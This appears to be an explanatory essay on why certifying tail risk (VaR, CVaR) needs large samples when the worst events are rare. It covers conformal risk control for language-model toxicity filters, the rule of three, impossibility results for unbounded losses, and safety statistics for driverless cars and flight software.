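# Why controlling tail risk takes so much data when the worst events are the rarest

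## What does it mean to control tail risk?

Tail risk is the harm in the worst few outcomes of a system or decision. The name comes from the tail of a probability distribution, the thin far end of its graph. The idea began in finance, where it describes a portfolio's losses on its worst days, and engineers now also apply it to robots and language models.

Judging a system by its worst case or by its average can lead to bad decisions. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path through the rubble, and if it plans for the average case, it may take a route that ends the mission. Tail measures fall between these two approaches because they consider a chosen share of the bad outcomes, not only the single worst.

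### Loss, VaR and CVaR

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Suppose a system answers 1,000 requests. Nothing goes wrong on 995 of them, so their loss is 0. The other 5 each have a loss of 1, the largest possible loss, B. For now, we assume these 1,000 requests are everything that can happen.

The expected loss is the average, 5/1,000 = 0.005. It would be the same if each of the 1,000 requests had a loss of 0.005, so it doesn't distinguish five disasters from a thousand trivial losses.

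Value-at-Risk (VaR) at tail level β is the β-quantile of the loss, the smallest value such that at least a fraction β of the losses are at or below it. Here the 99% VaR is 0, because 99.5% of the losses are 0. It would still be 0 with ten failures but would jump to 1 with eleven. Another drawback is that pooling risks can raise VaR, which Akella and colleagues count against its use in robotics. Each copy of this system has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one of three independent copies fails is about 1.5%, so the VaR of their total loss is 1.

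Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1−β of outcomes. If five of 1,000 requests fail with loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, the worst 1% is ten requests: the five failures and five requests with loss 0. The 99% CVaR is therefore 0.5.

Those five zeros matter because CVaR is often defined as "the average loss beyond VaR", and that definition fails here whether or not "beyond" includes losses equal to VaR. The losses strictly above 0 average 1, while the losses at or above 0 are all the losses, and they average 0.005. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) notes that the definition requires a loss distribution that is continuous at the quantile. A system that mostly does no harm instead has a large probability mass there, at zero. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) works out the general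 case, in which CVaR includes only as much of that mass as is needed to fill the tail. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) also uses a large mass at zero with a few active cases, and describes this as the mathematical structure of rare-event learning.

The same two mathematicians had earlier found a formula that avoids sorting outcomes altogether. It comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

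CVaR = min over c of { c + E[(loss − c)₊] / (1 − β) }

Here c is a trial threshold, E is the expected value, and (loss − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the average excess over c = 0 is 0.005, so the expression equals 0 + 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, as before. Between 0 and 1 the expression equals 0.5 + 0.5c, which rises with c, and below 0 it equals 0.5 − 99c, which rises as c falls. The minimum is at c = 0, which is the VaR.

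Every value of c in the formula gives an upper bound on the true CVaR, so if we fix c in advance, we can bound a tail average by bounding an ordinary average.

Notation varies between the sources. Akella and colleagues use β for the tail fraction, so a value of 0.01 in their paper corresponds to 0.99 here.

### Estimating, certifying and controlling

In practice, the 1,000 requests are a sample from a larger stream and don't include everything that can happen, so we now have to distinguish three jobs.

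Estimating the risk means giving a best guess of it. For this sample, the formula gives an estimate of 0.5. The estimate would have been 0.3 if the sample had contained three failures, and 0.8 if it had contained eight.

Certifying a fixed system means showing that its risk is at or below a target level α, with at most a chosen probability δ of being wrong. This requires an upper confidence bound rather than a best guess. The bound is a number computed from the data that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1−δ. For losses that are either 0 or 1, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends the exact bound from the binomial distribution. With five failures in 1,000 and δ = 0.1, that bound on the failure rate is about 0.0093. Dividing it by the tail fraction of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.93 on CVaR. So although the data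 give a CVaR estimate of 0.5, we can certify only that CVaR is at most 0.93, which is close to its maximum of 1.

A missing certificate is not a finding of danger, of course. The system may be fine and the sample too small to show it.

Controlling risk means adjusting a setting, λ, until the system's risk is acceptable. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), λ is the cut-off for a toxicity filter. A language model writes several candidate responses to each prompt, an automatic scorer rates their toxicity, and the filter keeps only those that score below λ. The loss is the worst human toxicity rating among the responses kept. If the filter keeps none, the system declines to answer and the loss is 0. Raising λ never removes a response, so it never lowers the loss.

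A risk-controlling procedure is a rule for choosing λ from data. The version that Bates and colleagues set out runs as follows:

1. Choose α and δ before looking at the data. They suggest thinking of 10% as a typical δ.
2. Set aside n past cases with known losses that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration data.
3. For each candidate λ, work out the loss that each calibration case would have produced under that setting.
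4. From those losses, compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at that λ.
5. Begin at the most cautious setting and loosen it step by step for as long as the bound stays below α. Deploy the last setting that passes.

The procedure can check many settings without adding to the chance of error, because the true risk moves in only one direction as λ changes. To end up with a setting that is too loose, the procedure has to pass the one where the true risk crosses α, which happens only if the bound there is too low. That error has probability at most δ. Bates and colleagues wrote mainly about expected loss, but the argument works for any risk, including CVaR, that moves in one direction with λ and has a valid bound at each setting.

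The argument also assumes that the calibration cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad one gets a cautious setting.

### What a guarantee promises

Under the guarantee just described, the calibration sample leads, with probability at least 1−δ, to a setting whose true risk is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α on average over all the calibration samples one might have drawn. The method adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss B to the calibration data, then picks the least cautious λ whose average loss on this enlarged set is at most α.

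In the running example that average is (5 + 1)/1,001, just under 0.006, so the system passes for a target of 0.006 on expected loss. On the same data, the high-probability rule would need a target of about 0.0093. The expected-loss guarantee allows a lower target because it is weaker. Some calibration samples may lead to settings whose risk is above α, as long as others make up for them. In an experiment on finding tumours in images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α = 0.1 and repeated the procedure over 1,000 random splits of the data. The risk averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average met the target, but with a spread that wide a good many of the splits almost certainly came out above 0.1, though part of the spread is just noise from scoring each split on 781 images.

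*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends this average guarantee to CVaR by fixing c in advance, as above. The tail is then defined over the calibration draw and the next case together. Someone who calibrates once and deploys once would probably prefer the high-probability guarantee, especially if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe.

Guarantees can also be finite-sample or asymptotic. A finite-sample guarantee holds for the n at hand, while an asymptotic one holds in the limit as n grows and gives no definite assurance at n = 1,000. This matters when failures are rare, because the standard asymptotic bound is the sample average plus a multiple of the estimated spread. If a system fails once in 200 requests, about 61% of samples of 100 requests contain no failure. In those samples the average and the estimated spread are both 0, so the "upper bound" on the risk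 is also 0. A bound that should hold 90% of the time therefore fails at least 61% of the time. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the asymptotic bound also fell short of its stated reliability unless the sample was large, especially when the true mean was small.

Papers on tail risk don't always label their guarantees reliably, so it is worth checking whether a guarantee holds at finite n or only as n goes to infinity. The toxicity-filter paper's introduction claims finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem behind its main method holds only as n goes to infinity. That theorem also assumes a continuous loss distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where a share of the losses are exactly zero. Chen and colleagues do describe alternative bounds that hold at finite n, which they call conservative.

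### The scarcity claim

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) call tail risk control "fundamentally costly" because the events behind conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) "are precisely those that are least frequently observed". Their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, is about controlling this risk as data arrive.

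That claim is one sentence in the paper's introduction, with no proof, citation or figure for how much data is needed, and none of the paper's theorems states it. A later remark attributes the slower convergence of the paper's guarantee partly to learning from rare events, but that remark is only about one algorithm's rate. Some version of the claim is probably true, but it combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

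Tail estimates can be noisier than estimates of the mean in absolute terms without being noisier in relative terms. In the running example, one extra failure moves the estimated mean by 0.001 and the estimated CVaR by 0.1, a hundred times as much. But the CVaR is also a hundred times the mean here, so both estimates change by the same percentage. Which comparison matters depends on what the estimates are for. The claim that tail estimates are noisier is stronger when they are compared with an average to which every case contributes something.

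A sample may also miss the events that matter. This is worse than ordinary noise because a sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero and an apparent spread of zero, so we can't tell from the sample whether it is misleading.

Caution can also reduce performance. As Chen and colleagues point out in the toxicity-filter paper, a system can meet any risk target by refusing to answer, but nobody wants such a system. In the 2026 paper, they compare their method with a filter whose cut-off they fixed using the first 1,000 samples. That cut-off was so low that CVaR stayed well under the target and the language model became, in their judgement, severely over-cautious. This was one baseline in a test built to favour adaptive methods, so the result shows that caution can reduce performance unnecessarily, but not how large the loss has to be.

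Caution also has two separate downsides. A filter that blocks harmful answers will block some good ones even if its owner knows the risk exactly. Yeh and colleagues give a medical example, in which a tumour detector that must miss very little raises more false alarms. Rarity doesn't cause this trade-off. Scarce data add the second downside, an extra margin of caution equal to the distance between the true risk and the bound that the data can support.

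Calling a data requirement "fundamental" is a strong claim, because it means that no method can avoid the requirement without further assumptions. One method's poor performance isn't evidence of that. For example, the simplest bound in Bates and colleagues' paper, which they include only for illustration, adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average. In the running example, this gives a bound of 0.039 on expected loss, compared with 0.0093 from the exact binomial bound. Most of that gap comes from the crude formula and disappears with a better one.

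An argument adapted from *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) compares two systems. One never fails. The other fails with probability p just above 0.001, which puts its 99% CVaR just above the target of α = 0.1. Over 1,000 requests, the second system has about a 37% chance of not failing at all, in which case its record is identical to the first system's. Any deterministic procedure that certifies a clean record of 1,000 requests will therefore certify the second system about 37% of the time, far more often than a δ of 0.1 allows. The procedure can avoid this error only by refusing to certify clean records of that length, but then it can't certify the system that never fails either. Better statistical methods can't distinguish identical records, so certification requires either more requests or knowledge about the system that rules out the second possibility.

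## How many observations does it take to rule out a rare event?

1,000 requests without a failure are not enough to distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails about once in 1,000 requests. The number of requests needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose each trial produces some event with probability p, independently of the other trials. One trial misses the event with probability 1−p, so n trials all miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ. No number of trials can show that the probability is zero, but enough of them can show that it is below p. For confidence 1−δ, we need (1−p)ⁿ to be at most δ, and taking logarithms gives:

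n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1−p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

The approximation works because −ln(1−p) is close to p when p is small. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so we need about 3/p clean trials. That means 300 for an event with a probability of 1 in 100, 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 3 million for 1 in 1,000,000.

So if the event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper confidence bound on p is 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a given complication can rule out only rates above about 10%.

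Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of trials needed by only 2.3, while ruling out an event ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. In the previous section's example, showing that the failure rate is below 0.001 would take about 2,300 requests without a failure at δ = 0.1 and about 3,000 at δ = 0.05.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate has to be about 58 times lower than the limit. So 3/p is a minimum, and anyone who plans a test of that length is counting on the system being far safer than it needs to be.

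If one event does occur, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. We now need the chance of seeing no more than one event to be at most 5%. For rare events that chance is e^(−np)(1 + np), which falls to 0.05 when np is 4.74. The same calculation works for higher counts:

| Events observed | Trials needed to rule out a probability of p (95% confidence) | Upper bound divided by observed rate |
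|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | – |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 2.6 |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 1.7 |

The tester has to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 3/p trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 4.7/p trials, the system gets a second chance to pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly p would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

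Most systems can fail in more than one way. Suppose there are ten ways, and none has occurred in 1,000 trials. If the ten probabilities sum to s, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−ns), so the 1,000 trials limit the sum to 0.3%, the same bound as for each kind of failure alone. Adding the ten separate bounds would give 3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to the rule of three partly because combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. That is a fair objection to adding the bounds, but it does not apply to bounding the sum directly.

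### Why a better method can't shorten the record

A cleverer analysis cannot reduce the number of trials needed. The previous section showed this for deterministic procedures by comparing a system that never fails with one that fails with probability p, since both can produce the same record with no failures. The argument also covers procedures that decide partly at random.

The failing system produces a clean record with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so a procedure's chance of certifying it is at least (1−p)ⁿ times the chance of certifying the flawless one. The guarantee allows the procedure to certify the failing system with probability at most δ, so:

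chance of certifying a system that never fails ≤ δ / (1−p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 27%. A procedure that randomizes its decision can therefore certify a flawless system that often, while a deterministic one never can, but this is hardly a practical improvement. Certifying the flawless system every time requires (1−p)ⁿ to be at most δ, which is the zero-event bound again, so the simple rule does as well as any method can on this evidence.

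The argument assumes that the two systems differ only in their failures. Data on near misses might distinguish them sooner, but only by adding evidence to the record.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that most of the available data carry little information about the events that matter. They contrast it with the better-known curse of dimensionality, where the data requirement often grows exponentially with the number of variables. They say that the requirement grows "dramatically" as events get rarer, but for counting events it grows only in proportion to 1/p. It still becomes very large because p can be extremely small. Liu and Feng mention a possible target of fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile for driverless cars, and by the rule of three, showing that cars meet it would take 30 billion miles without a death.

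### Measuring a rare rate

We often need to distinguish between two failure rates, as well as check whether a rate is below some limit. Suppose one system fails with probability p and another with probability 2p, and we have to tell which is which.

After 1/p trials, we expect one failure from the better system and two from the worse. The best rule is to guess "better" if there has been at most one failure. If the two systems were equally likely beforehand, this rule is right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin flip, because both systems produce zero, one or two failures fairly often.

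A useful test might require the worse system to pass at most 5% of the time and the better one at least 80%. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, this takes about 9.7/p trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. Requiring the better system to pass 95% of the time raises this to about 16/p. Distinguishing rates closer together than p and 2p takes far more trials, because halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number.

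The general rule comes from the spread of the count. In n trials the expected number of events is np, and the standard deviation is about √(np). Dividing by n gives a typical error of √(p/n) in the estimate of p. As a fraction of p, this is:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

The precision therefore depends on how many times the event has occurred. An error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, however rare the event is. For a one-in-a-million event, that takes about 100 million trials.

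One reasonable objection is that the absolute error, √(p/n), gets smaller as events get rarer. With 10,000 trials, it is 0.001 when p is 0.01, but only 0.00001 when p is one in a million. Someone who just wants to know p to within 0.001 therefore needs fewer trials for the rarer event. If each event does only modest harm, I expect most people would accept that level of precision, and they would be right to.

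The expected cost of a rare event is hard to estimate when the event does great harm. Take one event with a probability of 1 in 100 that costs $1,000, and another with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 that costs $10 million. Both have an expected cost of $10 per trial. After 10,000 trials, the typical error in the estimated cost is $1 for the common event and $100 for the rare one. The rare event doesn't occur in 99% of such samples, so they give an estimate of $0. The other 1% give an estimate of $1,000 or more.

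Liu and Feng make a similar point about predicting what other road users will do. When dangerous behaviour has a probability of around 10⁻⁶, a small absolute error in that probability can be fatal.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of these formulas because deaths are rare per mile and the official statistics are detailed. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, they found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

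That assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, they calculated that the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. (Their 20% is the half-width of a 95% interval, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10%, so 96 is close to the 100 occurrences above.) A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

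These larger figures rest on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using because it is inaccurate at low crash counts. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a record with no deaths, and it matters little for a 20% improvement, where the calculation involves dozens of deaths. For large improvements, though, the approximation gives too few miles. For a fleet with half the human death rate, RAND's formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, with only six expected deaths, while the exact calculation for telling p from 2p gives nearly 1.8 billion.

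The human rate has since risen and fallen slightly. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the regulator's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, though a half-year figure isn't strictly comparable. By the rule of three, the test would take 252 million miles at the 2024 rate, 272 million at the 2025 rate and 294 million at the early 2026 rate. As Kalra and Paddock warned, the benchmark keeps changing, and safer human drivers make the test longer.

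Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND report. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the upper confidence bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the 2025 human rate.

But Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026 and reported no finding of fault against the Waymo in any of them. In an August crash in Dallas, police said a car had knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). That crash happened after the mileage count ended, so if Metzger's three include it, at most two occurred within the 271.3 million miles.

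Two events in that distance give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the human figure. But the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 2.3, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from eight times safer than human drivers to half as safe. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths on all kinds of road, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes in a few cities.

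Leaving out crashes that weren't the Waymo's fault would restore its clean record, but the human benchmark would then have to leave out blameless drivers too. That would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage. Waymo makes no claim about deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Claims about injuries are much better supported. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published differences imply about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. With 183 events, the relative error is about 7%, so chance can't explain the gap.

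The figures imply about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, against an expected 58. An observed count of three gives an upper bound of 7.8, so the reduction is at least 87% if we take the human benchmark as exact. Waymo marks some crashes as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, and a few missing cases could matter with a count this low. But if the count were six, the reduction would still be at least 80%.

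There is also evidence from outside the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The study included only the 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the overall crash rate was 4% higher.

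The same 271 million miles are plenty for injuries but too few for deaths, because deaths are much rarer. Waymo collected those miles by carrying the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer could demonstrate safety before releasing the cars to the public, which they thought impossible by test-driving alone.

### Flight software

The requirement for flight software is much stricter. Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, discuss a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for software on which an aircraft's safety depends. Both conclude that testing alone can't show that software meets this target.

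By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the flight target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One test rig would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand rigs running in parallel would need 340 years. The death rate for human driving is 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles an hour, so the flight target is about 270 times stricter.

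Waiting for evidence from service doesn't help much either. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software, they would log 30 million hours a year and need a century to reach 3 billion. By then the manufacturer would surely have changed the software, and hours logged on an old version count towards a new one only if we assume the change introduced no new faults.

Justifying trust in such software therefore requires evidence beyond a count of failure-free hours. For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend adding methods such as simulation and accelerated testing.

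### Repeated trials under one condition

All these totals are for independent trials. The derivation multiplied 1−p by itself n times, which is valid only if each trial is drawn independently from the conditions the system will meet in use.

The clearest violation is running a deterministic program a million times on the same input. The output is the same every time, so the runs amount to one observation.

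In most testing, the trials are partly dependent on each other. Suppose a developer runs a million trials, with 10,000 under each of 100 conditions, such as a particular road in particular weather. If the condition alone decides whether the system fails, there are only 100 independent observations. A record with no failures then shows only that fewer than about 3% of conditions cause failure, whereas a million independent trials without a failure would show a failure rate below about 3 in a million.

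If the condition only partly decides the outcome, a standard formula gives the effective sample size. With m trials per condition and a correlation of ρ between trials under the same condition, it is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this example, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size from a million trials to about 9,900, which raises the bound from 3 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. The formula describes the spread of an average, so it is only a rough guide for rare events. We also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because we need some failures to see whether they cluster. We therefore have to assume a value for ρ in the case where we most need to know the effective sample size.

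*Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* calls an unknown condition "persistent" when it keeps one value throughout an observation instead of being redrawn for each part. Similarly, if a thousand cars running the same software drive through the same city-wide power cut, the fleet has encountered only one power cut, even though it has driven thousands of miles in it.

Waymo's mileage has limits of this kind. According to its safety page, the cities it covers get no appreciable snow, the company has driven few miles on freeways, and most of its results combine all software releases. The combined figure therefore describes the average release rather than the latest one, which passengers ride with. Combining them is still reasonable because splitting the data would leave too little for each release. If one release had driven 20 million miles without a death, for example,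 the upper bound on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

Conditions missing from the data are a worse problem, because more trials of the same kind don't help. Suppose these conditions will make up a fraction w of future use. The system might fail every time they occur, so without further assumptions the best bound on its overall failure rate is about 3/n + w. If w is 1%, the bound stays above 1% however large n becomes.

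## Why do larger possible losses demand more data?

The zero-event bound counts every failure the same, however much harm it does. But under a limit on expected loss, an event that does more harm has to be rarer, and it takes more cases to show that it is.

### A higher ceiling

Suppose a system causes a loss of B with probability p and otherwise causes none. Its expected loss is pB, so to show that this is at most α, we have to show that p is at most α/B. Putting α/B into the zero-event bound gives the number of cases we need, all of them without a loss:

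n ≈ ln(1/δ) × B/α

For example, a shop that automates its refunds might accept an average loss of 10 cents per refund (α = 0.1). To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, it needs about 30 refunds without a mistake if a mistake can cost at most $1 (B = 1), and about 30,000 if a mistake can cost up to $1,000 (B = 1,000).

The amount of data needed depends on the largest possible loss, B, and the acceptable average loss, α, only through the ratio B/α. Measuring losses in cents instead of dollars therefore changes nothing, and a larger B requires no extra data if α rises in proportion. More data is needed when B grows and α stays the same.

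An all-or-nothing loss, which is either 0 or B, is the hardest case. If no loss can exceed B, the expected loss is at most B times the probability of any loss. An expected loss above α therefore requires nonzero losses to occur with probability above α/B, and a long enough record without losses rules that out. So the formula holds for every distribution of losses between 0 and B.

For B = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the crude Hoeffding bound from the first section requires about 150 million clean cases, because n grows with the square of B/α under this bound. The standard empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed spread of the losses, requires about 86,000, within a factor of three of the minimum.

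A record without losses doesn't show how large a loss could be, so analysts have to assume a value for B, the largest possible loss. Suppose two analysts have the same 30,000 cases without a loss. The first assumes that no loss can exceed 1,000 and certifies an expected loss of at most 0.1. The second assumes that a loss could reach 1,000,000 and can certify only an expected loss of at most 100.

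### No ceiling at all

As the largest possible loss B grows without limit, so does the required sample size n. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no other method avoids this. If we know nothing about how large the losses can be, no sample size gives a useful distribution-free upper confidence bound on the mean.

The proof moves a tiny probability to an enormous loss:

1. Suppose a procedure takes n cases and returns an upper bound that is valid with probability at least 1−δ for every distribution of losses. Apply it to a system that never causes a loss, and choose any number K, such as a million.
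2. Now imagine a second system that behaves in the same way, except that with probability τ it causes a loss of K/τ. Its expected loss is K.
3. By making τ small enough, we can make it almost certain that n cases miss this event, which leaves the two systems with identical records. The procedure therefore returns a bound below K almost as often for the second system as for the first.
4. For the second system, a bound below K is wrong, which may happen with probability at most δ. So the procedure can return a bound below K for the flawless system with probability at most δ too.

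Since K could be any number, the procedure must return an infinite bound at least 95% of the time when δ is 0.05, even for a system that never does any harm. As *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) puts it, "we can get a confidence set, but not a useful one". Suppose we have a million cases and the harmful event has a probability τ of 1 in 100 million. About 99% of samples would miss the event, but a loss of 10¹⁴ would raise the expected loss from zero to a million.

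*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) follows the original theorem's 1956 proofs, which go beyond this sketch to cover procedures that use randomness and those in which we decide as we go whether to collect more data. Even if we knew that the mean was one of two given values, we could not reliably determine which from any sample.

This is consistent with the law of large numbers, under which the sample average approaches the true mean as n grows. For each distribution, some sample size is large enough, but that size depends on the distribution, which we don't know, and no single size is large enough for all of them.

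To get a guarantee, we need an actual number for the ceiling on losses, or for something that serves the same purpose. Knowing only that a ceiling exists doesn't help, because both systems in the proof have a largest loss (0 for the first and K/τ for the second), and so all their moments are finite.

Without a ceiling on losses, data can't put an upper bound on the mean loss, so they can never show that a system is safe. They can still show that it is dangerous by putting a lower bound on the mean. If losses can't be negative, Markov's inequality implies that a loss of at least 20 times the mean has a probability of at most 5%. So if we look at a single case and its loss is 2,000, we can say with 95% confidence that the mean is at least 100. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests of this kind, which assume only that the observations are non-negative.

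A similar result holds for CVaR. In *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020) studied how to find which of several options has the lowest CVaR when each trial of an option reveals one random loss. A rule that picks the right option with probability at least 1−δ needs an average of at least ln(1/(4δ))/V trials, where V measures how easily the data distinguish the true situation from the most similar one in which a different option is best. With no restriction on the losses, V is zero, because moving a tiny probability to an extreme loss can raise an option's CVaR to any level while leaving its data almost unchanged. The required number of trials is then infinite, however far apart the options' CVaRs are.

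VaR requires no such restriction, since a tiny probability barely moves a quantile, however large the loss. But this is because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, which is presumably what someone worried about catastrophes cares about most.

### What restores a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to assume a known upper limit on the loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains, in its chapter on estimating averages, why an assumption of this kind is necessary. Conformal risk control also assumes an upper limit, B, and adds an imaginary case with that loss to the calibration data.

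Sometimes the ceiling follows from how the system works. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) estimates averages by running random simulations of a model. If each run has a fixed number of steps and the model limits how much can accumulate at each step, multiplying the number of steps by that limit gives a safe ceiling for the run. For runs of unlimited length, the paper proves that the model's structure still allows a guarantee in theory, but the resulting bound isn't practical. It instead offers a guaranteed lower bound on the average, which can't show that a loss is small.

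We can also impose a cap by counting every loss above B as B. This suits an insurer whose policies limit each payout to B, but not a regulator trying to prevent disasters, because the guarantee doesn't cover the part of a loss above B.

When there is no credible ceiling, a bound on a moment can replace it. The moment of order 1+κ is the expected value of the loss raised to the power 1+κ, so for κ = 1 it is the average squared loss. Suppose we know that this moment is at most M for some κ above zero. An event with probability τ and loss L contributes τL^(1+κ) to it, so L can't exceed (M/τ)^(1/(1+κ)). The most that the event can add to the expected loss is therefore:

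τL ≤ M^(1/(1+κ)) × τ^(κ/(1+κ))

This shrinks as τ shrinks, whereas the hidden event in the proof above added K however small τ was. A sample of n cases can easily miss an event with a probability of around 1/n, so we have to allow a margin of order n^(−κ/(1+κ)) for such events.

For a record with no losses, the same inequality gives the required number of cases exactly as the ceiling did. The table uses M = 1, so that the assumptions are comparable with a ceiling of 1:

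| What we know about the loss | Clean cases needed for α = 0.1 (95% confidence) | Increase in n that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 1 | 30 | 2 times |
| Average squared loss at most 1 (κ = 1) | 300 | 4 times |
| Moment of order 1.5 at most 1 (κ = 0.5) | 3,000 | 8 times |
| Moment of order 1.1 at most 1 (κ = 0.1) | 300 billion | 2,048 times |

So a weak moment assumption makes a guarantee possible in principle without making it affordable.

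Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give the same rate for CVaR. Their result requires independent cases from one distribution, losses that are never negative, and a moment of order 1+κ that is at most M, with κ between 0 and 1. (They write κ as λ.) For a fixed system, with probability at least 1−δ, the true CVaR then exceeds the sample CVaR by at most:

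(2/(1−β)) × M^(1/(1+κ)) × (ln(2/δ)/n)^(κ/(1+κ))

They also claim that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions, which fits the argument about hidden events. The leading 2 in the formula is less certain, because their proof ends with an unspecified constant in its place, so I wouldn't use the formula as it stands to certify anything.

The companion statement, about the sample CVaR being too high, has a more serious problem. The derivation of the inequality behind it gives a power of 1/δ, which grows much faster than ln(2/δ) as δ shrinks. The paper then appeals to "known results" for the logarithm. For a plain sample average, the logarithm can't be right in general, because one enormous loss can push the average too high too often. But overestimating CVaR makes a tester too cautious rather than too confident.

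Choosing M is harder. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two distributions can be almost impossible to tell apart from data while their moments are arbitrarily far apart. In practice, they suggest estimating the moment from a sample and multiplying it by a reasonably large factor, but they admit that justifying this takes further assumptions, which are just as hard to check. So a moment bound, like a ceiling, has to come from knowledge of the system, and it is probably harder to have good intuitions about. Most people can say something about the worst loss a refund could cause, but few could put a limit on the average of the loss raised to the power 1.1.

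### Why typical samples understate a heavy-tailed mean

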